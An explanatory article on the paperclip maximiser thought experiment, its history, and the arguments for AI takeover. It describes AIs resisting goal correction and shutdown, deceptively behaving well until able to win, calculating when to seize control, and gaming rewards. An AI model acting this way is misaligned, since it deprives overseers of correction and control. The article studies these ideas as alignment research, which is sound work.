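# The Paperclip Maximiser and the Types of AI Takeover Scenario

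## What is the paperclip maximiser, and what is an AI takeover?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in which an AI far more intelligent than any human has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and eventually turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example in 2003, and it has become the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone.

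In an AI takeover, AI systems end up making the most important decisions, and their goals are bad by human standards. Writers have described many such takeovers, some sudden and some so slow that nobody could say which day they happened. The paperclip story is the best-known example, so people easily mistake its particular features for features of AI takeovers in general.

### The example in the 2003 paper

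Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is a paper of about six pages that aims only to give a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, and it discusses paperclips in two sentences. Its subject is superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community can achieve things no single person could, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with it.

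The first of the two sentences comes in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom warns against picturing such a machine as a kind of person, and gives two examples of motives that people rarely or never have. One machine has the top goal of serving humanity, or even one particular human, and has no wish to free itself. The other has a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resists with all its might any attempt to alter it. Both examples support the modest claim that a machine's intelligence does not determine what it will want, and the passage describes no harm from either machine.

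Three sections later, Bostrom discusses the risk that people will fail to give a superintelligence a benevolent goal. Its builders might decide that it should serve only themselves. Or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing its goal system. This could produce a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips, and which starts transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not say what the mistake was. No one in the paper orders the machine to make paperclips, and the only factories are the ones it builds. He then describes a subtler failure, a false utopia, in which the machine brings about a world that people would now call desirable but that turns out to have permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

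Three assumptions surround these two sentences, and they do a good deal of the work.

The first concerns how quickly AI might go from human level to superintelligence. Bostrom thinks this step is easier than getting from the technology of 2003 to human-level AI, so it may be very quick, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years".

The first superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and could invent new technologies, including weapons capable of disarming a nuclear state, so "quite possibly, it would be unrivalled". It could kill its opponents, persuade them or block whatever they tried. Even a superintelligence on an isolated computer with only a text interface might convince its handlers to release it.

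The remaining assumption is that the machine has a single, explicit top goal. Bostrom argues that such a machine would not choose to replace that goal. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it could change itself to want Y instead. It has to judge this option by its current goals, and a future self that wants Y will do less for X, so the agent declines the change. Bostrom means this as reassurance, since a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. But the same reasoning applies to any top goal, including making paperclips. Bostrom adds that the argument need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all. It does apply to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", which is how he recommends building superintelligences.

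He hedges the first two assumptions with words like "perhaps" and "quite possibly", which other people tend to leave out when they tell the story. They also tend to leave out his conclusion that humanity should develop superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could help against other dangers such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology.

Later writers gave the paperclip maker a more exact form. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, describes an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. The entry attaches to this agent a utility function, meaning a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The score grows in proportion to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. If a possible history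 of the universe contains n paperclips, and these last t₁, t₂, … tₙ seconds, its score is

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

The agent estimates the expected value of U for each available action and picks the action with the highest. U counts only paperclips, so two futures with the same number of paperclips get the same score, whether or not anyone is alive in them. The agent never treats its work as finished, however high the score.

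### Why paperclips?

The thought experiment could have used almost any object. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on a site where AI safety researchers publish and debate, says paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips suggest little danger and stir little emotion. This makes them a better example than winning wars or curing cancer. A reader who pictures a military AI that kills people will blame its military purpose, and one who pictures a cancer-curing AI may start to weigh the cure against the harm.

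Bostrom gave a similar account when the journalist Angela Chen interviewed him for the 2014 article *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* He thought science fiction had led people to expect a hostile organisation that programs its software to conquer the world. He wanted an example with a harmless, ethically neutral goal and no evil motives, so that any danger would have to come from a powerful, nonhuman agent without common sense.

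Bostrom has explained that he does not expect this particular disaster, and one reason for choosing paperclips is that no one will build a paperclip maximiser. The objection that no sane company would tell a superintelligence to maximise paperclips is therefore weak. A better objection would have to show that intelligence leads to decent goals, or that an AI with a bad goal could not do much damage.

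### Where the example came from

The paperclip example came from Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, or both. Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the 1990s, both men wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humanity past its biological limits. By December 1998 they were arguing there about whether superintelligent beings would be moral, the question the paperclips later illustrated. Surprisingly, Yudkowsky (1998) was the more optimistic of the two. He held that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, people can rely on superintelligent beings to follow the same reasoning. In an earlier reply, Bostrom had written that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he did not see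 why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence.

By 2003 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. On 11 March of that year, in a thread with the subject line "who cares if humanity is doomed", he told the mailing list that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have no redeeming qualities, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this looks stupid to humans only because they judge it with all their moral faculties. No one seems to have found an earlier mention of the example. He made the remark in passing, without a story around it, and gave no sign that he was presenting a new idea.

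Bostrom presented his paper about five months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden around the end of July. The message shows that Yudkowsky used the example in public first, but not that he thought of it first, because authors usually write conference papers well ahead of the conference. The paper cites two works by Yudkowsky, one on an AI that talks its way out of confinement and one on friendly AI, but does not credit anyone for the paperclip example. The two could have come up with it separately or in conversation.

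Yudkowsky is not certain who came up with the example. In a podcast interview with the writer Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he said, "As far as I know, it's me", and a moment later, "It could still be Bostrom." He remembered replying to someone who thought that humans had no right to constrain things smarter than themselves, because these would surely create something worthwhile. He recalled fearing an AI with a more or less random goal that happened to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. The March 2003 message is much less detailed than this account. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older, fuller message, but apparently no one did.

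This uncertainty shows in the edit history of *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place. Its editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between him and Yudkowsky around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. They also renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", because Yudkowsky says he meant a goal that an AI acquires by accident, while most people thought he meant an order from its makers.

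Whoever began it, the example caught on quickly among people who discussed the future of AI. In a February 2004 message to SL4, another mailing list on the subject, Yudkowsky (2004) was answering Keith Henson, and neither man needed to explain why they were talking about paperclips. Henson had suggested that a machine turning everything into paperclips might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, start making report covers, and finally reconsider whether to stick papers together at all.

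The wider public met the example through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014 and which reached a *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August. In the book's version, unlike the paper's, the disaster starts with an ordinary industrial task. The AI manages production in a factory, and its final goal is to maximise the making of paperclips. Three years later the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. According to Rhizome's 2017 review, *Bostrom's Basilisk*, the player begins by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, spends the proceeds on automation, and soon plays the stock market, which brings in money far faster than selling paperclips. The game ends when no matter remains in the universe to convert.

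### What counts as an AI takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. It is not a takeover if people hand those decisions to machines whose goals they would endorse on reflection, or if an AI with bad goals does serious harm while people keep control of the future. A takeover need not involve violence, extinction or a moment of seizure, and it can involve one AI system or many. Bostrom's false utopia would qualify, although its inhabitants might be alive and content.

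An *agent* is a system that has goals and chooses its actions to reach them. A system has more agency the more its goals concern the world at large and the better it can carry out long plans on its own. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with a final goal. For the machine in the story, paperclips are the final goal, and steel, electricity and money are instrumental goals.

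*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom thought it might last only days. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. In Bostrom's scenario, the first superintelligence has no rivals and would have such a lead. An outcome is *unipolar* if a single AI system ends up in control and *multipolar* if several do.

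In these terms, the usual paperclip story combines a very fast takeoff, a fully agentic AI, and a unipolar outcome. The definition of a takeover doesn't require that combination, and other scenarios combine these features differently. Even in the 2003 paper, Bostrom leaves some room for alternatives. He points out that artificial minds are easy to copy and could soon exist in great numbers, and says only that efficiency might favour putting the computing power into a single one. The Alignment Forum entry gives the standard version, in which the machine keeps improving its own intelligence until it is far above the human level, but it also describes a second. In a society that had already handed most of its work to machines, an AI of barely human ability might take over the rest using some fairly narrow trick, and make its paperclips without first becoming superintelligent.

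## Why would an AI that wants only paperclips harm people?

A paperclip maximiser harms people because it can make more paperclips that way, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An AI can be extremely intelligent and still have paperclips as its only final goal.
2. An AI with that goal has reason to stay in operation, to keep the goal, to gather resources and to improve its own abilities.
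3. People could switch the AI off or change its goal, and they use matter and energy that could become paperclips. The AI would therefore make more paperclips if it took control away from them.
4. The AI is capable enough to succeed.

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains most of these ideas in passing. He and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro worked them out over the following decade.

### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

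The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have enormous skill at these things and use it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

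He admits a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a superintelligence that wants paperclips.

Bostrom gives two reasons why even a very intelligent AI might not be stopped by the fact that turning people into paperclips is wrong. First, David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could know that killing is wrong and not care. Second, even if Hume was wrong and anyone who fully understands morality feels moved to act on it, an AI might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand morality in this way. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would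 rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still plan competently around his preference, for example by booking painful dental work for Tuesdays. Predicting what a machine will do requires knowing about this kind of competence, whether or not it counts as rationality.

The thesis establishes only that such an AI is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply people could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. He thinks a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the missing premise explicitly and calls it alignment difficulty. The premise is that the makers of an AI will struggle to be confident, before release, that it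 has the values they intended. Tarsney is unsure whether this is true.

### The same means for many different ends

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help achieve a wide range of final goals. If this is true, people can predict part of what an AI will try to do without knowing its final goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls these instrumental goals "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks the word suggests an inner urge that the AI may not have. For example, most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, since trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

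*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, describes a chess-playing counterpart to the paperclip maximiser, a robot that wants only to win as many games as possible against good players. This harmless-sounding goal gives the robot a reason to avoid being unplugged, since it would then win no more games, and a reason to seek more computing power, which would help it win more.

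Bostrom lists five of these goals, and the paperclip maximiser has a use for each. It wants to survive, because there will be fewer paperclips if it isn't there to make them. It wants to keep its present goal. It wants to become more intelligent, because a better planner finds better ways to make paperclips, and it wants better technology, because that gets more paperclips out of a tonne of steel. It also wants resources, which means matter and energy in the long run and probably money at first.

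All five have exceptions. Software can copy itself, so an AI may not mind losing any particular copy. More intelligence is not always worth the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. And an agent may gain little by going after resources if it lacks the technology to use them efficiently, or if competitors have already taken them. Bostrom says that nobody fully understands how other superintelligences would change these calculations. His argument that an AI would expand without limit is therefore strongest when a single AI has no rivals, as in the usual paperclip story. Such an AI might expand even if it cared only about its home planet, because it could use material from elsewhere to build defences and computers for planning.

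Philosophers disagree about how widely instrumental convergence holds across different goals, and whether the mathematical results in its favour prove much. But the paperclip maximiser is an easy case, because every extra paperclip raises its score and it can always turn more matter into paperclips.

### Why it would resist correction

As Bostrom argued in 2003, an agent judges a proposed change to its goal by the goal it already has, which can make a bad goal hard to correct. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 10²⁰ paperclips if it stays as it is, and a million if its programmers make it care about human welfare instead. It will refuse the change, even if it would be content afterwards.

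He made an exception for minds with many competing desires, such as human ones. In his 2012 paper, he gave the example of someone who does not much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. People make such decisions without feeling that they are betraying themselves. An AI with a similar mix of desires might accept or resist correction, and the argument gives no way to tell which.

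Even an AI with one clear goal might sometimes change it. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goals others can inspect. It may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that it doesn't lose good deals for lack of trust. It might also drop a part of its goal that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision. Omohundro also discusses exceptional systems that would want to modify their own goals. These exceptions are unlikely to help programmers who have given an AI the wrong goal, because the AI in Bostrom's examples changes its goal only when doing so serves the goal it already has.

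### Where people come in

People could obstruct the paperclip maximiser by switching it off, altering its goal or building a rival AI. They also use things it needs. Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

These reasons matter at different times. People threaten the AI most while they can still stop it. Once they can't, they threaten it very little, and only the matter and energy remain as a motive. Human bodies would not add much, because all of them together make up less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass. But people also need farmland, water, breathable air and sunlight, so the AI would have to leave the planet habitable to keep them alive. That would mean making far fewer paperclips, and an AI that gives no weight to human lives has no reason to make any fewer.

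At first, people would also be useful to the AI, because it would make fewer paperclips without them to run mines and power stations. Bostrom accepts that people might arrange matters so that an AI can best achieve its goal by serving them. But the AI would stop cooperating if it came to expect more paperclips from destroying humanity.

### When is it worth the risk?

An AI that tries to seize control might fail and end up making no paperclips. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that how likely an AI is to attack depends on how much utility it expects from conflict compared with cooperation. An AI with a poor chance of winning is less dangerous because it has less motive to attack and would probably lose if it did.

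The comparison fits into one line. The AI seizes control if

p·U(win) + (1 − p)·U(lose) > U(comply)

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and U is the utility of each outcome, or how much the AI values it. Suppose that complying yields a million (10⁶) paperclips for certain, while trying to seize control has a 1% chance of yielding 10²⁰ paperclips and otherwise yields none. The better choice for the AI depends on how it values additional paperclips.

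| Utility of n paperclips | Complying | Seizing control, p = 1% | Seizing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| n (linear) | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ | p is above 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Rises to 1 at a million, then stays flat (capped) | 1 | 0.01 | never |
| log₁₀(1 + n) (logarithmic) | about 6 | 0.2 | p is above about 0.3 |

The AI with linear utility values every paperclip equally. To it, a 1% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is worth a trillion times as much as a certain million, and it would still take the gamble if the chance of success were only slightly better than one in a hundred trillion. The capped AI gets everything it wants by complying, so attempting a takeover could only leave it worse off. The AI with logarithmic utility values each tenfold increase in paperclips about as much as the last. For it, winning is worth 20 and complying about 6, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above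 6/20, or 30%.

People could use this difference to bargain with an AI. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose that companies train AIs to value additional resources less the more they have, so that they would, for example, take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. People could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Without such training, an AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over would have to be offered more than half the universe, according to *Risk-Averse AIs*, and it might well not believe the offer. In the paperclip example, an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is worth 5 × 10¹⁹ to the linear AI, but to the logarithmic one it is worth no more than a guaranteed 10¹⁰, or one ten-billionth of the total. Shulman had proposed a similar idea some years earlier in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*.

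Offering the AI paperclips in exchange for obedience works less well as it grows stronger. At a 90% chance of a successful takeover, the logarithmic AI would want about 10¹⁸ paperclips, a hundredth of everything it could hope to seize. The formula also doesn't predict when the AI would make its attempt. Even the linear AI, which prefers a 1% chance of success to a lifetime of obedience, would do better to wait a year if its chance would then be 50%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar AI that plans to tamper with its own reward and needs to stop people from shutting it down when they find out. It would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Years of good behaviour from an AI too weak to take over are therefore poor evidence about its goal.

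### Asking for a million paperclips

One simple precaution is to ask the AI for a fixed number of paperclips. Bostrom considers variants of this request in *Superintelligence*, and most of them fail for the same reason.

Limiting the number of paperclips can still leave the AI with a reason to continue. If its goal is to make at least a million, a sensible AI would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or have false memories. It would therefore carry on, since a few more paperclips would make success slightly more likely. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, but the AI could keep recounting the ones it has, inspecting each for defects, and building more computers to work out how it might have gone wrong. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 would reduce the doubt but not remove it. Bostrom had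 already made this point in 2012 with an AI whose goal was to make 32 paperclips.

He also considers having the AI accept the first plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. A person would think of building one factory, but the AI might first think of taking over the world and then making the paperclips, which would also meet that threshold.

The counting examples show what Bostrom calls *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and ruins humanity's future as a side effect. His other example is an AI that converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In *perverse instantiation*, an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its programmers never intended, as when an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces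 into permanent grins. The original paperclip maximiser can do harm in both ways, through its factories and through a quantity of paperclips that no one wanted. An AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips does harm only through its factories and computers.

It is less obvious that leftover doubt would drive an AI to seize control. Suppose an AI that wants a million paperclips is 99.9999% sure it has made them, so stopping has an expected utility of 0.999999. Control of the Earth would let it keep checking until its doubt fell to one in a billion, but this would add less than a millionth of a unit of utility. If people would respond to a failed rebellion by melting down the paperclips, the AI should rebel only if its chance of failing is below about one in a million. But if they would just switch it off and leave the paperclips alone, it loses nothing by trying, because it wanted to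 survive only for the sake of the paperclips, and those now exist. Even a slim chance of winning is then enough, unless the fighting itself would endanger the paperclips.

In Bostrom's footnote about the 32 paperclips, the AI likewise keeps acquiring resources if doing so has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility. A limited goal can therefore make people considerably safer while they can still destroy what the AI has made, but it protects them much less from a superintelligence that is almost certain to win.

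A deadline helps more. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from goals with limits in time and space, such as having fun tonight. If the goal is to have made a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to act even if it still has doubts. It could still do something terrible before then, but it would have little time to benefit from a conquest. The same paper cites the view that AIs will probably acquire open-ended goals anyway, because developers have strong incentives to build them that way. Bostrom does not claim that the problem is insoluble, and he mentions goals that penalise plans with very wide effects, but he warns that people will find it much easier to believe they have a solution than to find one. All these remedies also assume that programmers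 can give the AI the goal they intend, which is a separate problem.

### What the conclusion depends on

The argument depends heavily on the AI being an expected-utility maximiser, which always picks the action with the highest expected score, as the agent in Arbital's version of the example does. Omohundro expected advanced AIs to become maximisers, relying on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, according to which any agent that chooses differently can be exploited into losing assets for nothing. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not show that an AI will be driven to become one. No real machine can calculate the expected utility of every possible action, so it can only approximate the ideal, and the benefits of getting closer may not justify the effort. Tarsney adopts the assumption in his own mathematics but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption",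 and he doubts the argument that training would weed out every other kind of agent.

The AI's goal must also leave out human welfare. A maximiser that cared enough about human lives would place little value on a victory that killed people, and might do better by complying. Adding a goal such as making staples would not have this effect.

A linear AI will gamble on almost any chance of success, p, but if p is 1%, it fails 99 times in 100 and people learn what it was trying to do. Bostrom's scenario therefore requires an AI that is able to win. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) rejects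 Bostrom's scenario because it requires an AI that can rapidly get better at predicting its surroundings by modifying itself. Benthall uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits to this. If that is correct, an AI could not gain overwhelming power just by rewriting its own code, but it might still become powerful because its owners bought it more computers or because people put it in charge of more and more of the economy.

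## What kind of mistake does the example illustrate?

Bostrom's 2003 paper attributes the paperclip disaster to a mistake by well-meaning programmers but does not explain the mistake. Later writers have explained it in three ways.

In the simplest version, a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI does so. In another, a company wants an AI that will run its factory well, but training scores the AI on how many paperclips the factory makes, and the AI learns to care only about that number. In a third, the company asks for and rewards the right thing, but the AI still learns to want something as pointless as paperclips.

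Each version ends with the same machine, and the argument about why it would harm people applies to all of them, but they call for different precautions. The factory owner should have chosen better words. The company that counted paperclips needed a better measure of good management. The company that did both things right needed a way to find out and change what its AI had come to want. The objection that today's AIs understand instructions too well to make such a mistake can also defeat one version and barely weaken another.

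### A wish that comes true too literally

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) applies the myth to machines, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the harmless case. The Roomba's designers know that its owner wants a clean floor, but the Roomba has no goal. It runs a procedure that usually works, and if a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, it smears the mess around the living room. A machine that looks for its own ways to carry out an order is more worrying, because people cannot foresee all the ways it will consider.

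Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes in full an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which the goal is nobler than making paperclips. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since cancer kills a person every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the whole biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living human several tumours, because this is the fastest way to run the trials. The Alignment Forum entry points out that an AI told simply to eliminate cancer could do so by vaporising everyone. Both orders sound reasonable, and they omit only constraints that a doctor would not need to be told.

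*AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from Toby Walsh's book *God AI*, still presents the danger as a badly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. This reading fits Bostrom's 2014 factory manager better than the machine in his 2003 paper, because nobody told that machine to make paperclips.

It also assumes that a superintelligence would adopt its orders as a final goal and interpret them word for word. A medical researcher told to "cure cancer as quickly as possible" does neither. Whether an AI does either depends on how its makers trained it, so a careless instruction can't be the whole explanation.

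### Rewarding the wrong thing

Developers usually train modern AI rather than writing a goal into its program. Training gives the AI a numerical reward for some of its actions and makes those actions more likely in future. Nobody can measure exactly what people want, so developers usually reward something measurable that tends to accompany it. *Outer misalignment* occurs when the training objective rewards something other than what people want.

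Thorstad retells two well-known small examples. One system was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and was rewarded for how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. Another was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for having few dry ones in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

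In these cases, both systems did what they had been rewarded for. Nobody had worded an instruction badly, and neither system had misread one. The equivalent in the paperclip example is an AI manager rewarded only for output, which gives it no reason to avoid accidents or waste, or to consider whether anyone wants the paperclips.

The mistake is easy to fix when the designers can see what went wrong. For example, they could reward the Lego system for where the red brick ends up. It is harder to fix when people can't list everything that matters to them, or when the AI is clever enough to fool whoever gives the reward.

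### A goal nobody chose

Even a perfect reward might not give an AI the intended goal. *Inner misalignment* occurs when the AI acquires a goal that differs from the objective used in training. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well as the chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees in a place full of them, learned to chop as fast as it could and destroyed the forest in new surroundings.

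In both cases, the wrong goal had produced good results during training. An agent whose goal is to collect keys and one whose goal is to open chests behave in much the same way as long as every key is needed for a chest, so a training process that rewards behaviour cannot select one over the other.

Yudkowsky says he meant his tiny molecular squiggles to illustrate this kind of mistake, but he doesn't fully accept the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment, which other people coined years after he began writing about the problem. He has said that he sees no clear division between them. The key-collecting agent is one example of why someone might doubt the division. Its designers could have prevented the problem by including spare keys in the training levels, which makes it look like a fault in what they rewarded after all.

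In an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky explained why an accidental goal would involve tiny objects. Many possible goals are scored by counting things of a certain kind. An AI with a limited amount of matter scores highest on such a goal by making each thing as small as it can be while still counting. Similarly, people buy a cookie for a dollar and not for $100,000 because they want money left for other pleasures. He added that his argument does not depend on size. The objects could equally be giant mechanical clocks or nickel squiggles as big as a solar system, provided they are worthless even to someone with very broad-minded ideas about value.

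When pressed for a number, Yudkowsky guessed that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles. He admitted that he had never considered the question before that day, and thought his guess was probably off by no more than a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. One in four is odds of 1 to 3, and multiplying or dividing those odds by a hundred gives a range from about 0.3% to 97%, so the estimate rules out very little.

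Ngo gives a more general argument for expecting squiggles, though he does not claim to endorse it. A mind becomes more intelligent partly by compressing what it knows, as a scientist does when replacing a table of measurements with a law. If the same thing happens to its goals, they will become simpler. The simplest goals, he suggests, add up the value of many small, separate parts and apply everywhere. For example, "as many squiggles as possible" is simpler than "as many squiggles as possible in this room" because it does not require a definition of a room.

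Training may not prevent this. An AI that made squiggles in front of its trainers would lose reward, but one that understood its situation could behave well for the time being, so that people would trust it and give it more freedom later. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its long-term goal, so training could simplify that goal without anyone noticing.

Ngo compares this with how some philosophers arrive at an extreme form of utilitarianism. They start from ordinary moral beliefs, look for a simple principle behind them, and conclude that the universe should consist of whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Many intelligent people understand that reasoning but keep their complicated values, so it is unclear how strongly intelligence leads to simple goals.

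An AI that behaved well only as an act would need an excellent understanding of what people want. People who fear inner misalignment therefore picture a machine that understands its makers but does not care what they want, rather than one that misunderstands them.

### Don't language models already know what people mean?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and can usually identify the purpose of an instruction. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this makes these models much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

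Thorstad agrees, and tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. It also rejected hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut, because the game awards points for chests.

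These answers are a good reply to the King Midas reading, because an AI does not need to be told every exception to a request if it interprets the request as a sensible person would.

They also help somewhat with outer misalignment, because developers can ask a language model to judge whether an AI's work is what people would want, instead of counting paperclips. Yudkowsky answered a similar suggestion by pointing out that even a perfect judge would have to be connected to the AI by something physical, such as a person who presses a button. An AI that wanted the button pressed could drug the person or build a robot to press it. The critic he was debating expected human supervisors to stay in control, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. That seems right for an AI whose work people can follow, but much less certain for a superintelligence.

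The conversation with GPT-4o is only weak evidence about inner misalignment. It tested what the model knows, and a model can know what is right without being motivated to do it. A squiggle maximiser waiting for an opportunity would have given the same answers. Thorstad himself remarks that a system planning to disempower humanity would hardly advance its goals by revealing the plan. A better test is to watch what models do when they could gain by misbehaving, and researchers have run many such experiments.

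Still, understanding may make the right motives more likely. Those who expect inner misalignment often compare training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that evolution could not have made humans care about genetic fitness as such, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, picks up concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its training, before developers start to shape its behaviour.

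Carlsmith adds that fairly basic training methods have produced good behaviour that mostly carries over to new situations. He thinks people who count each alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard should also count ordinary good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. He still finds it quite plausible that the motives behind this behaviour are strange, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people.

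### What training might produce instead of paperclips

Many AI safety researchers now worry about an AI that wants the reward itself. Such an AI would do well in training on any task, so training would give it no reason to want anything else.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by a group that works on AI safety, extends this worry to several neighbouring goals that would serve an AI equally well in training. Three of them are:

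- **Reward on the current episode.** An episode is a stretch of work whose actions share a reward, such as one programming task.
- **Return on the current action.** Some training methods strengthen an action at time t according to its return, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. An AI with this goal cares only about the return on whatever it is doing now.
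- **Continued deployment.** The AI wants to be the one that people go on using, even if it has to give up some reward to get there.

If training gives a single, undiscounted reward at the end of each episode, every action in the episode has the same return, and an AI that wants return behaves just like one that wants reward. Developers could not tell from the AI's ordinary work which goal it had. The difference might still matter a great deal for safety, because taking over the world with one action is close to impossible.

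Like Ngo, Redwood Research appeals to simplicity, but it arrives at a different goal. A squiggle maximiser that behaves well in training does so only because it reasons that good behaviour will lead to squiggles later, and it has to be ready to stop if that is no longer true. If this extra reasoning never makes a difference during training, it may disappear and leave an AI that just wants the reward. Redwood Research is considering how much reasoning an AI needs to get from its goal to good behaviour, while Ngo is considering how simple the goal itself is. Neither Ngo nor Redwood Research says how strong the pressure towards simplicity would be, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce any of these goals.

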